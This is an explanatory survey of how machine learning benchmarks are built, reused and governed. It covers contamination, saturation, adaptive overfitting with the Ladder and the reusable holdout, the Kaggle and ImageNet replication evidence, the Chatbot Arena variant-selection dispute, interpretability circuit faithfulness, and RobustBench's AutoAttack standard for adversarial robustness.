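# Open Robustness Benchmarks for Interpretability and Reasoning: What Makes a Shared Baseline Last and How It Is Governed

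## What a shared benchmark is and how its scores can mislead

In machine learning, a benchmark is a set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that a research community uses to compare methods or models. Researchers have built benchmarks for image classifiers, for language models that solve mathematics problems or write code, and more recently for tools for studying the inside of a neural network. A benchmark is open when anyone can obtain its tasks, or most of them, and run a system on them. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and policymakers increasingly rely on them, so it matters how long a score stays informative and who may change or withdraw the tasks.

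Benchmarking became a norm in the late 1980s. As Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) recount in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, the US defence research agency DARPA had funded years of machine translation and vision research that did not deliver what was promised, and it needed a way to tell whether systems had improved. It adopted the Common Task Framework, under which researchers received public data for a narrow problem and the agency judged their systems on data they had not seen. Freiesleben and Zezulka count four parts in a benchmark of this type: a problem, a dataset split into training and evaluation items, a metric, and a leaderboard (a public ranking of the scored systems). *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) adds that a community of researchers must take up the dataset and metric as a shared framework for comparison.

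### Training, validation and test items

A task from *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that explain language models, shows how organisers usually divide the items. A model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". The team generated 40,000 such sentences and sorted them into four sets. Researchers use the training set to search for the parts of the model that produce the answer, and the validation set to choose their method's settings. They check progress on a public test set, which anyone can download. The ranking that counts comes from a private, or held-out, test set. Researchers upload their results, and the organisers score them on sentences that nobody outside has seen. These sentences use names and objects absent from the public training and test sets, so a method that relies on a particular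 name such as "Mary" gains no advantage.

Benchmarks test systems on unseen items for a statistical reason. If a system f answers n test items, its benchmark score is its average error, (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where ℓ measures how wrong an answer is. This score is meant to estimate the expected error, E[ℓ(f(X), Y)], over all the items that the organisers might have drawn. Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions under which the estimate is fair: the test items are independent of the system, they are independent draws from one distribution, and there are enough of them.

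A baseline is a simple or established system that the organisers score under the same rules as new entries, so that new results can be compared with it. The harness is the software that presents tasks to a model, gives it any tools or memory, and collects its answers. A version is a frozen, labelled release of the items, scoring and harness together, and scores are comparable only within one version. *An MLCommons Scientific Benchmarks Ontology* (2025) explicitly requires the data to be frozen, with no later additions or curation unless the benchmark specifies them, so that the test doesn't change. Maintenance and retirement have received less attention. The framework in Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* (2024) has 19 criteria for a benchmark's documentation and three for its maintenance. It has none for retirement, because nobody can grade the retirement of a benchmark still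 in use.

### How a score loses its meaning

Adaptive overfitting is a gain in score that comes from choosing methods by their results on the same test set and disappears on new items of the same kind. For example, a team that submits five hundred variants of a classifier and keeps the top scorer has selected partly for luck on the test items. In theory, reusing a test set can cause severe overfitting, but the measured effect has often been mild.

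A benchmark is contaminated when its test items or their answers are in the model's training data. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, gives the example of a coding benchmark whose items came from a popular tutorial site, and on which the models trained on that site score highest. Contaminated scores can still be stable from run to run. Organisers can check for contamination by hiding a unique string among the items and seeing whether a model reproduces it, or by comparing accuracy on items written before and after the model's training data ends.

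A milder form of contamination occurs when a model has trained on a benchmark's practice questions. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) calls this "task contamination" and distinguishes it from leaked test items. A model that has seen three school mathematics problems may have to reason its way through the fourth, whereas one that has seen ten thousand may be completing a familiar pattern. Hiding the test set does not prevent this. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' essay *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* compares the problem to an exam in which the weaker student has crammed harder, and suggests training every model on the same task data before the test.

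A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so close to the ceiling that they no longer distinguish between systems. The standard example is MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which current methods reach about 99.87% accuracy. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation by taking the ratio of the gap between the best and fifth-best scores to the standard error of that gap, then computing exp(−ratio²), which approaches 1 as the leaders become indistinguishable. By this index, 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks showed high or very high saturation.

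That count depends heavily on Akhtar and colleagues' decision to replace the number of test items with its square root, which they made to stop very large test sets from dominating. For example, a 1,000-item test with a best score of 95% and a fifth-best of 93% has an index of 0.89 and counts as saturated when treated as about 32 items, but has an index of 0.03 when treated as 1,000. In their sensitivity check, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands when they switched between the two treatments, although the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.92). The ranking is therefore better supported than the headline figure that nearly half of the benchmarks are saturated.

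Faulty items have wrong answer keys, ambiguous wording or broken grading. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) reproduces a problem in which Allan has 40 cannolis and buys 60 more, along with "40 fewer corns than the number of cannolis". This could mean 40 fewer than the 60 he buys or 40 fewer than the 100 he then has. These faults matter most when systems score close to the maximum, because a handful of bad items can then outweigh the real difference between two systems. Nwadike and colleagues point to "platinum" revisions of popular test sets, in which researchers corrected the items one by one. The corrections sometimes changed the ranking of models.

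Changing the harness can change a score even when the model and the questions stay the same. On 1,000 school problems, Kutakh found that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 97.9% when it reasoned in words, 97.2% when it wrote one program per problem, and 96.4% when it wrote and ran code step by step. This 1.5-point spread is about as large as many of the gaps on leaderboards. Akhtar and colleagues also found that a single benchmark often had several leaderboards, with different set-ups and scoring criteria.

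The last failure is a test that does not measure the ability it is supposed to measure. One question in MMLU, a widely quoted collection of multiple-choice exam questions, asks which fallacy treats a lack of evidence as proof, and a model can answer it by recalling a definition, without reasoning. Psychologists say that a test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks for this property. About 78% of the benchmark papers defined what was being measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, and only 53% of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark measured it. Larger test sets and tighter error bars do not fix this problem, because they only make the estimate of the wrong quantity more precise.

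### Three meanings of robustness

An image classifier is robust if it still gives the right label when someone deliberately alters the image. An attacker searches for a change δ to an image x that is too small for a person to care about but makes the classifier give the wrong label. Researchers require the size of δ to stay below a limit ε and count an image as correctly classified only if no permitted change succeeds. Since nobody can try every δ, a weak attack can miss changes that would succeed and make the classifier look more robust than it is.

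A reasoning system is robust if it still answers correctly when a problem is reworded, even very slightly. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses 677 pairs of school problems in which the second version has new character names, or has "5 dollars" in place of "$5", and it counts a "flip" whenever a model solves the original but fails the variant. Counting problem by problem is more informative than comparing averages. When Kutakh changed names and numbers, Claude Haiku 4.5 (reasoning in words) fell from 97.9% to 96.6% because it failed 18 problems it had solved in their original form and solved 5 it had failed.

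Harsher alterations separate models more, but what they test is less clear. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) took problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and disguised the text in 13 reversible ways, such as spelling each word backwards or writing the problem in a zigzag across a grid. They told the models how to undo each disguise. The leading commercial models mostly coped, while models with downloadable weights lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the disguised prompts. A refusal earns no marks, but it doesn't show whether the model could have done the mathematics. A model may also fail to decode the text and never reach the problem, which is why Golikov and colleagues added a separate experiment with undisguised problems.

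In interpretability, robustness is a property of the researcher's explanation of how a model works, not of the model itself. An explanation is robust if it still holds on new data and in new models.

### What an interpretability method produces

Mechanistic interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by identifying the internal components and computations that cause it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual work as breaking the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and then testing the proposal. A common product is a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a particular behaviour. For the sentence about Mary and John, a circuit would be the components and connections claimed to pick out the right name.

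The trouble is that there is usually no answer key. If researchers knew the true circuit, they could count how many of its connections a method found and how many it wrongly included. In a trained language model they do not know it, so they fall back on faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit on its own reproduces the behaviour of the full model. Mueller and colleagues compute it as

f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)],

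where m is the model's preference for the right answer over a chosen wrong one, N is the full network, C is the network with only the circuit left working, and ∅ is the network with every component knocked out. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model and 0 that it recovers nothing.

A faithful circuit can still be a poor explanation. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran a standard method for finding circuits on a mixture of addition problems and questions about which object is in which box. It returned a single circuit, with faithfulness scores of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. A circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, so the model was evidently doing something different on each task. The single circuit's faithfulness scores did not reveal that the method had lumped the two together.

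An interpretability method can produce a plausible result even when there is nothing to find. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis reported activity related to human emotions. The paper collects cases in which interpretability methods produced convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. It recommends using a randomised network as a baseline. This removes some false findings, but it does not solve the problem that a large network may contain several pathways that can each produce a behaviour, so that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. Researchers can test methods against a known answer by building small networks whose mechanism they know in advance, but Sharkey and colleagues warn that methods developed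 on toy models may not carry over to the systems people care about.

The remaining test is whether a circuit works on new data. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks, found a circuit for each variant, and tried it on the others. Both circuits transferred in only 43 of 136 pairs. The faithfulness of one circuit, found on questions about the first object in a list, fell from 0.93 to 0.27 on questions about the eighth. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compares 75 circuits for copying a sequence, taken from five models, and concludes that circuits with different connections carry out the same computation. This is more compatible with Rai and colleagues' results than it first appears. All nine of their pairs from a similar sequence-completion task transferred in both directions, while 101 of the 136 pairs came from the box task, where most did not. How well a finding generalizes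 seems to depend on the task, and comparing lists of connections is a poor way to find out.

Less is known about new models. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) argues that the field has no clear principles for deciding when a mechanism in one model should exist in another. He tracked a very simple component, which attends to the preceding word or word fragment, through repeated training runs of four small models. It appeared at about the same point in training each time, but its position in the network varied much more. A benchmark that required the component to be in the same place would mark a correct finding as a failure.

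### Open items and hidden items

Most of the checks described so far were possible because people could read the questions. Kutakh and *Fragile Reasoning* both built their tests from GSM8K, a public set of school mathematics problems, and Bean and colleagues found that 43% of the benchmarks they reviewed reused data from earlier ones. Outsiders can also find errors in an open benchmark's answer key or rerun a surprising result. But developers can train on public questions too, either deliberately or accidentally when they scrape the web. The Max Planck essay notes that statistical theory prescribed keeping test sets locked away, but practitioners put them on the internet.

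Keeping test items hidden makes it harder for developers to train on them, but it also prevents outsiders from inspecting the answer key. Outsiders have to trust that whoever holds the items has written them well, shows them to no favoured developer and will keep running submissions. The items may also not stay fully secret, because organisers often have to send them to a company's own servers to test its commercial model, which makes the set semi-private at best. Some organisers publish the design of the questions but withhold the questions themselves, as with the safety benchmark AILuminate.

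Researchers have not settled whether hiding a benchmark's test items keeps it useful for longer. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, and they advise against relying on secrecy alone. But their sample had 56 public benchmarks and only four private ones, too few to rule out a sizeable benefit. Saturation is also the wrong test of secrecy, because scores on a hidden test set also approach the maximum when models improve at the task.

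## What repeated use does to a test set: theory, Kaggle and ImageNet

Researchers may score thousands of methods on one popular test set. In theory this is safe if they choose all the methods before seeing any results. Suppose they fix k methods in advance and score each one on the same n items. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every measured accuracy is within

ε = √( ln(2k/δ) / (2n) )

of the method's true accuracy. As Blum and Hardt (2015) set out in *The Ladder*, the chance that at least one of the k scores is off by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives the formula.

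With n = 10,000 items, k = 1,000 methods and δ = 0.05, ln(40,000) is about 10.6 and ε is about 0.023, or 2.3 percentage points. It would be 1.4 points for a single method and 3.0 points for a million. The number of methods makes little difference because it is inside a logarithm.

### Why feedback breaks the bound

In practice, researchers look at a score, change their method and try again, so their later methods depend on the test items. Blum and Hardt constructed an attack that shows how badly the bound can then fail. The attacker submits k random lists of answers to n yes/no questions whose answers are hidden, keeps the lists that score above 50%, and submits their majority vote on each question. This last entry beats 50% by on the order of √(k/n), even though the attacker need not read the questions.

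The attack works because each list the attacker keeps has slightly more right answers than wrong ones. With 4,000 questions, a random list gets about 2,000 right, give or take 32. The lists above the halfway mark average about 2,025, so each is right on a given question about 50.6% of the time. If the attacker submits 1,000 lists and keeps about 500, these small advantages add up and the majority vote scores about 61%. It would still score 50% on new questions. For 1,001 methods fixed in advance, the bound would have allowed an error of only 3.6 points.

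Rounding the published scores doesn't help much. Kaggle, a company that hosts machine learning competitions, rounds them to five decimal places, but the attack works as long as the rounding error is below 1/√n, which is about 1.6 percentage points for 4,000 questions. Honest teams don't submit random answers, but they do something similar when they try hundreds of small changes and combine the ones that raised their score.

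### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Under Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, the organiser gives a team a new score only when the team has clearly improved. The organiser chooses a margin, say one percentage point, and computes each new entry's error rate on the test set. If this is lower than the team's best published error rate by more than the margin, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise the organiser shows the old number again, and the team learns only that it did not improve enough.

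With a one-point margin, the published score can change only about 100 times, however many entries the team submits. This limits how many different sequences of feedback the team could receive, and therefore how many methods it could arrive at by reacting to them. Blum and Hardt apply the bound for fixed methods to all of these methods at once. They show that the error in the published best score is at most on the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), so it grows very slowly with the number of entries k. Under ordinary scoring, the attack produces an error on the order of √(k/n). They also prove that no scheme can guarantee an error below the order of √(log(k)/n). The Ladder's guarantee covers only the best score so far, not the score of every entry.

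*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed another scheme, the reusable holdout. Researchers submit their classifiers to a program that keeps the test set hidden. The program compares a classifier's accuracy on the training set with its accuracy on the test set. If the two differ by less than a threshold (for example one point, plus a little random noise), the program returns the training accuracy, which the researcher already knew. If they differ by more, it returns the test accuracy with some noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget. Once the budget runs out, the program returns no more results. For a classifier with 95% accuracy in training and 94.6% on the test set, it would usually return 95%. If the test accuracy were 88% instead, it would return roughly 88% and deduct one from the budget.

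The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics that depend very little on any single record, and it prevents researchers from learning much about individual test items. The scheme guarantees, with high probability, that every answer is within a chosen tolerance of the true accuracy, as long as the number of classifiers that have overfitted the training set stays below the budget. The number of questions researchers may ask can grow exponentially with the size of the test set, but the budget can grow only roughly with the square of that size. Hardt (2015) explains this limit for general readers in *The reusable holdout*.

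Few leaderboards use either scheme. One likely reason is that the guarantees are weak for test sets of ordinary size. For 10,000 items and 1,000 entries, Blum and Hardt's theorem allows the Ladder's published score to be wrong by about 16 points at 95% confidence, even with the best choice of margin. The reusable holdout's guarantee is weaker still. Taken literally, the constants in Dwork and colleagues' theorem require about seven million test items to keep 1,000 answers within five points of the truth, even with a budget of one. These are worst cases, and the Ladder showed only a small bias when Blum and Hardt attacked it. But Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, proved that the number of items the Ladder needs grows with the cube of the precision, so halving the error takes eight times as many items. Hardt (2017), in *Climbing a shaky ladder*, reduced this to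 between five and six times as many by adding randomness.

Both schemes also require someone to control access to the test set. They can't protect a public one, because researchers can score their methods on it privately as often as they like. The reusable holdout needs a training score for comparison, and outsiders cannot compute one for a language model whose training data they don't know. The Ladder hides small improvements, which teams want to see. Organisers have mostly chosen simpler protections, such as the submission limits on Kaggle and MIB, or a separate test set for the final ranking.

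Special protection may also be unnecessary. Blum and Hardt ran 1,785 entries from a Kaggle contest on photo quality through a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, and the ranking was almost the same as Kaggle's. They suggest that researchers who use a test set only to check whether their latest method clearly beats their previous best are in effect already following the Ladder's rule.

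### Public and final scores on Kaggle

Kaggle's competitions allow a direct test of this because Kaggle randomly splits each hidden answer key in two. Competitors see their scores on the public part throughout the contest, but their scores on the private part, which decide the winner, stay hidden until the end. A team that has overfitted to the public part should therefore score worse on the private part.

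In *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues compared public and private scores in 120 classification competitions, each with at least 1,000 entries, and found little overfitting. In most of the 34 competitions that used plain accuracy, the average gap was less than two points and favoured the private score about as often as the public one. Five competitions had larger gaps. One had not divided its items randomly, another had drawn its 4,000 items from only seven people, and the other three had a public or private set of 90 to 209 items. Roelofs and colleagues do not count these five as overfitting, partly because the gap shrank among the very best entries, where overfitting should be worst. They suggest 10,000 items as a reasonable minimum for a test set.

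Some of the competitions tested the theory only weakly. The one with the most entries, on predicting voting outcomes, had 35,247 entries but also 249,344 public test items, and at that size the bound for fixed methods is only half a point. A speech recognition contest with 24,263 entries and only 3,171 public items is more informative. Damage from heavy reuse should be visible there, but the top tenth of entries scored about one point higher on the private items. In an insurance contest, the top entries did score about one point lower on the private items. Large gaps between public and private scores were also more common than chance would explain, especially among top entries, so there was probably some mild overfitting.

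Roelofs and colleagues compared scores and deliberately left out changes in rank. When hundreds of teams have nearly the same score, their ranks will change by chance on new items, even if nobody has overfitted. Roelofs and colleagues also question whether limiting the reuse of a test set makes results more reliable. Their data can't show whether it does, because the competitors were already under Kaggle's submission limits and could not see the test labels.

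### Rebuilding ImageNet and CIFAR-10

Image classification had fewer safeguards. For almost a decade, researchers had tuned their methods on the same two public datasets, ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories) and CIFAR-10 (tiny images in ten). In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new test set for each, repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. For ImageNet, they took 10,000 new photographs from around the same years on Flickr, the original source, and paid crowd workers to check the labels under the original instructions. For CIFAR-10, they collected 2,000 new images in a similar way.

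Every classifier did worse on the new images. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet, where the best model went from 83% to 72%. Recht and colleagues equate the ImageNet loss with about five years of progress. But the models stayed in almost the same order. On ImageNet, a straight line relates the two scores closely:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2 points.

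The slope on CIFAR-10 is 1.69, so a five-point lead on the old images became a lead of more than eight points on the new ones.

These slopes are the main evidence against adaptive overfitting. Recent models lost the least accuracy on the new images, although they had the most tuning on the old ones. If that tuning had inflated their scores, they should have lost the most. As Recht and colleagues acknowledge, this does not rule out overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same amount.

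Recht and colleagues think the new images were harder. Crowd workers had checked the labels by picking out the photographs in a grid that matched a category, and the share of workers who picked a photograph is its selection frequency. Recht and colleagues assembled three new test sets from the same pool. In the main one, which matched the original images, the average selection frequency was 73% and accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set. In the other two, the average selection frequency was 85% and 93%, and accuracy was 3.2 points lower and 2.1 points higher, respectively. All three sets had correct labels, but the choice of set affected accuracy more than the choice between almost any two modern classifiers.

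This is puzzling because the main set was supposed to match the old one in selection frequency. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) explain most of the puzzle in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*. Recht and colleagues had asked only about ten workers per photograph, so each measured frequency was partly due to chance. The Flickr pool contained many doubtful photographs, whereas the original ImageNet team had already removed most of theirs. A Flickr photograph that eight out of ten workers picked was therefore more likely to be a doubtful one that had scored high by chance. When Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 workers about each photograph, the average frequency was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new ones. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 of the 11.7 points of lost accuracy remained unexplained, give or take 1.5 points.

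Any overfitting that affected all models equally could account for no more than those few points, which also include the effects of every other cause. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (Anzaku, 2024) discusses another possible cause, a difference between the old and new sets in how many photographs have more than one valid label.

*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) suggests that so much reuse did so little harm because image classifiers are alike. If two models make mostly the same mistakes, luck on particular test items helps or hurts both, so a researcher who picks the higher scorer gains little from chance. Testing a thousand similar models therefore causes much less overfitting to the test set than testing a thousand unrelated ones. When the paper came out, it was still unknown whether this holds for other kinds of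 model.

### Are rankings more reliable than scores?

In the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay on benchmarks, the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who co-wrote *The Ladder* and the Kaggle study, says that accuracies change even between similar datasets, but the order of the models mostly stays the same. He therefore regards rankings as the main scientific product of a benchmark. Besides the rebuilt test sets, he cites ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible, except in size. When researchers trained the main ImageNet-era models on it from scratch, they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

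The lesson is weaker for models with similar accuracy, and leaderboard contests are usually between such models. The ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues tested ranged from 21% to 83% in accuracy, so it isn't surprising that differences of tens of points survived. The model in fourth place on the old images came first on the new ones, and the old leader fell to third, although both scored 72.2% on the new images.

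Language models raise a more serious difficulty, because outsiders don't know the extent of each model's task contamination. Two models with different amounts of practice on a task may swap ranks between tests without either having overfitted. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that models, as released, ranked quite differently on GSM8K and a related test, MathQA. The rankings became much more consistent after every model received the same preparation for the task. Earlier work prepared models by training them on example problems, as Hardt recommends, while this study used a form of reinforcement learning that needs no separate training data.

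So Hardt's conclusion can hold for language models, but only if evaluators first give the models equal preparation, which ordinary leaderboards don't do. The adjusted ranking shows which model is best after that preparation, but someone choosing a model to use today may care more about how the released versions compare.

Equal preparation is not always necessary. *SHELF* (2026), a benchmark of synthetic library records, compares 24 embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers that a computer can compare. On a subject-labelling task, the models ranked in a similar order on SHELF and two collections of real records. In an early comparison with fewer models, SHELF's rank correlations with the real collections were 0.88 and 0.78, where 1 means an identical order. The two real collections agreed more closely with each other, at 0.96.

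Combining many tasks into one ranking creates another problem. Hardt compares it to counting votes in an election with many candidates. Adding a few weak models to a popular multi-task benchmark can reorder the leading models even though their answers haven't changed. The more varied the tasks, the more sensitive the ranking is to such irrelevant changes.

Some Kaggle staff have concluded that contamination is now a bigger problem than overfitting. In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025) write that they were "deeply surprised" by how little harm reuse had done to older benchmarks. But every major language model they tested had detailed knowledge of Kaggle's standard test datasets. They advise treating a test as leaked once anyone posts it online or sends it to a model over the internet, and replacing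 fixed benchmarks with a steady supply of new tasks. Kaggle sells this kind of service, so its staff have an interest in the recommendation. The evidence from image classifiers can't settle the matter, because those models were trained on known data. Researchers have tried a closer equivalent for language models, a matched rewrite of GSM8K.

### Submitting many variants and publishing the best

A company can inflate its score without adapting a model to the test. Suppose it has ten variants of a model, each 80% accurate, and the organiser tests each on a separate random sample of 1,000 questions. Each score has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The best of the ten scores is on average about 1.5 standard errors too high, so if the company publishes only that one, it will report about 82%. A rival that submits a single model with a true accuracy of 81% will usually rank lower, despite having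 the better model.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated this practice on Chatbot Arena, then the best-known public ranking of chatbots. Visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which estimates each competitor's strength from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. A 100-point lead corresponds to winning about 64% of the time. Between January and March 2025, Singh and colleagues identified 27 private variants from Meta, which was about to release Llama 4, and ten from Google. Companies did not have to publish the scores of the variants they dropped.

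The two sides disagree about how much testing several variants raises a model's score. Singh and colleagues report inconsistent results from their simulations. A summary box in their paper gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while the main text gives about 50 points from testing 20. LMArena's operators object in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. They put the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and say that it disappears as new votes come in.

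Singh and colleagues also submitted the same model twice under different names. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked in between. LMArena replied that the difference is ordinary noise because the confidence intervals, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. This is correct, but a company that picks the best of many scores benefits from that noise. If these are 95% intervals, the standard error is about 11 points, and the best of 27 equally good variants would score about 21 points too high on average. That error is nearly twice LMArena's estimate and far below 100, and more votes for each variant would reduce it.

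Picking the best variant can also bring a real improvement. Singh and colleagues entered two different versions of a larger model. The versions scored 1097 and 1059, with nine other models between them, and part of that gap may be a true difference in quality. LMArena argues that helping companies find their best model is a proper use of a benchmark.

Private testing also gives companies data, because they receive the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%. When they raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related test, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed prompts and an AI judge instead of human voters, so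 the result may not carry over to the Arena. The experiment does show that training on Arena data can greatly improve a model's score on similar prompts.

There is also a dispute about fairness. Singh and colleagues write that only a few favoured companies knew they could test many variants. LMArena says its testing policy has been public since March 2024 and that any developer may submit as many variants as the site can handle. Both sides have a stake, since LMArena runs the leaderboard and several of Singh's co-authors work for Cohere, whose models compete on it.

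Singh and colleagues recommend that the Arena permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each company to a few variants at a time, for example three. They also want it to choose models for votes more evenly, remove open and proprietary models at equal rates, and disclose which models it has removed. They counted 205 models that the site had in effect retired, while its official list had 47. LMArena agreed to mark retired models clearly. It did not agree to publish every score, but it promised to label a released model's score "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 new votes, if the company had tested more than ten variants in parallel. New votes are a sound remedy for selection by luck, for the same reason that Kaggle's private test items are. But if the site counts old and new votes equally, a model with 2,000 of each will still have about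 half of its original inflation when the label is removed.

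## RobustBench: a standard attack for image classifiers

On Kaggle and Chatbot Arena, a score can be too high because a competitor picked the luckiest of many entries. In research on classifiers meant to withstand deliberately altered images, scores are often too high because the test was weak. University researchers in Tübingen, Lausanne and Princeton launched RobustBench, a public leaderboard, in 2020 to deal with this. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) sets out the leaderboard's rules.

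Its most popular ranking uses CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images. A digital image stores the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel as numbers from 0 to 255. The attacker knows everything about the classifier and may raise or lower each number by at most 8, which researchers write as ε = 8/255. At this size a change should not alter what the picture shows. The classifier's robust accuracy is

(1/n) Σ min 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ],

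where 1[…] equals 1 if the classifier f gives image xᵢ its correct label yᵢ and 0 if it does not, and the minimum runs over every permitted change δ, so one successful change is enough to lose the image. The leaderboard includes an ordinary, undefended classifier as a baseline. It labels 94.78% of the unaltered images correctly, and its robust accuracy is 0.00%.

### Why every score is an upper bound

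A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. Even if the attacker changes them only by whole steps, there are up to 17^3,072 altered versions, far too many to try. Researchers instead run an attack, a program that searches for a change that makes the classifier mislabel the image. If it finds none, the image counts as correctly classified. The measured score is therefore never below the true one, and an additional attack can lower it but not raise it.

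Most attacks follow the gradient. At each step, the attacker calculates how the classifier's error would change if each number in the image rose slightly, moves every number a little in the direction that increases the error, and cuts back any change larger than 8. The search can fail because the steps are too few or badly sized, or because the defence makes the gradient useless as a guide (gradient masking). The search then misses images that would fool the classifier.

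Many published defences owed their scores to failures of this kind. A late-2020 copy of the RobustBench website lists defences from the leading conferences ICCV 2019 and ICLR 2020 with robust accuracies of 0.28% and 0.26%. Earlier projects tried to track such cases. One, RobustML, collected developers' claims and relied on volunteers to test them, but Croce and colleagues report that volunteers did not submit tests often enough. Contests at NeurIPS in 2017 and 2018 had deadlines, so they captured only the best defences of the time.

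For some classifiers, researchers can also prove a lower bound. *Initial Query*, a page on the security researcher Nicholas Carlini's website, has a 2024 copy of the leaderboard with one such model. Its developers proved that it classifies at least 32.24% of the images correctly under any permitted change. It classifies 32.64% correctly under the attack, so the true figure lies between the two. The trade-off is low accuracy on unaltered images, at only 44.73%. For most models, provable bounds are far too low to be useful, and RobustBench ranks by upper bounds alone.

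### AutoAttack

RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, two of the leaderboard's creators, put together in 2020. Two are gradient searches that adjust their own step size. One increases the error measure that developers normally use in training, and the other uses a measure that stays the same when a defence multiplies all its outputs by a constant. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that produces a particular wrong label. The last, Square Attack, uses no gradients and makes random changes guided only by the classifier's outputs. Each attack runs only on the images that the previous ones failed to break.

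The documentation of the software package from Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues shows how this works on 50 images. A 2019 model classifies 46 of them correctly when they are unaltered. The first gradient search makes the model misclassify 19 of these, and the search with the other error measure adds one more, leaving 26 images, or 52%, correctly classified. A basic gradient attack from another software library had left 58%, which overstated the model's robustness by three images.

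AutoAttack has no settings for a developer to choose. Before it existed, each team chose the number of steps and step size for testing its own defence, and a poor choice made the defence look better. *Auto-ART* (2026), a survey of the field, describes the original tests of AutoAttack on more than 50 models and reports that the published figures were commonly over ten points too high. It also credits RobustBench with turning these tests into a continuing leaderboard. RobustBench's organisers run the attack themselves, so they do not depend on developers' figures.

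Small departures from the standard procedure can change a model's ranking. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) used a quarter of the test images and left out FAB, and its scores were about half a point higher than those on the leaderboard, which is enough to change the order of several neighbouring entries.

### Which models may enter

A fixed attack is fair only if it works reasonably well on every model, so RobustBench excludes three kinds of classifier on which the attack may not work well.

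RobustBench requires classifiers to have gradients that are not zero almost everywhere. If a defence rounds brightness values to a few levels, a tiny change usually has no effect on the output, so a gradient search has no direction to follow. An attacker can replace the rounding step with a smooth approximation, but the right one differs between defences, and searches that don't use gradients are weaker.

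Classifiers must also be deterministic. A model that adds random noise to its input may label the same image differently on two runs, which changes the definition of robust accuracy. The noise also makes the gradients unreliable. Classifiers must not run an optimisation procedure on each image before labelling it, because calculating gradients through such a procedure is very difficult or requires a great deal of computation.

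These rules exclude some real defences, such as randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and can offer provable guarantees. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the rules may bias the leaderboard, but they preferred reliable scores to accepting every defence and promised to lift a restriction once someone finds a standard test for the models it excludes.

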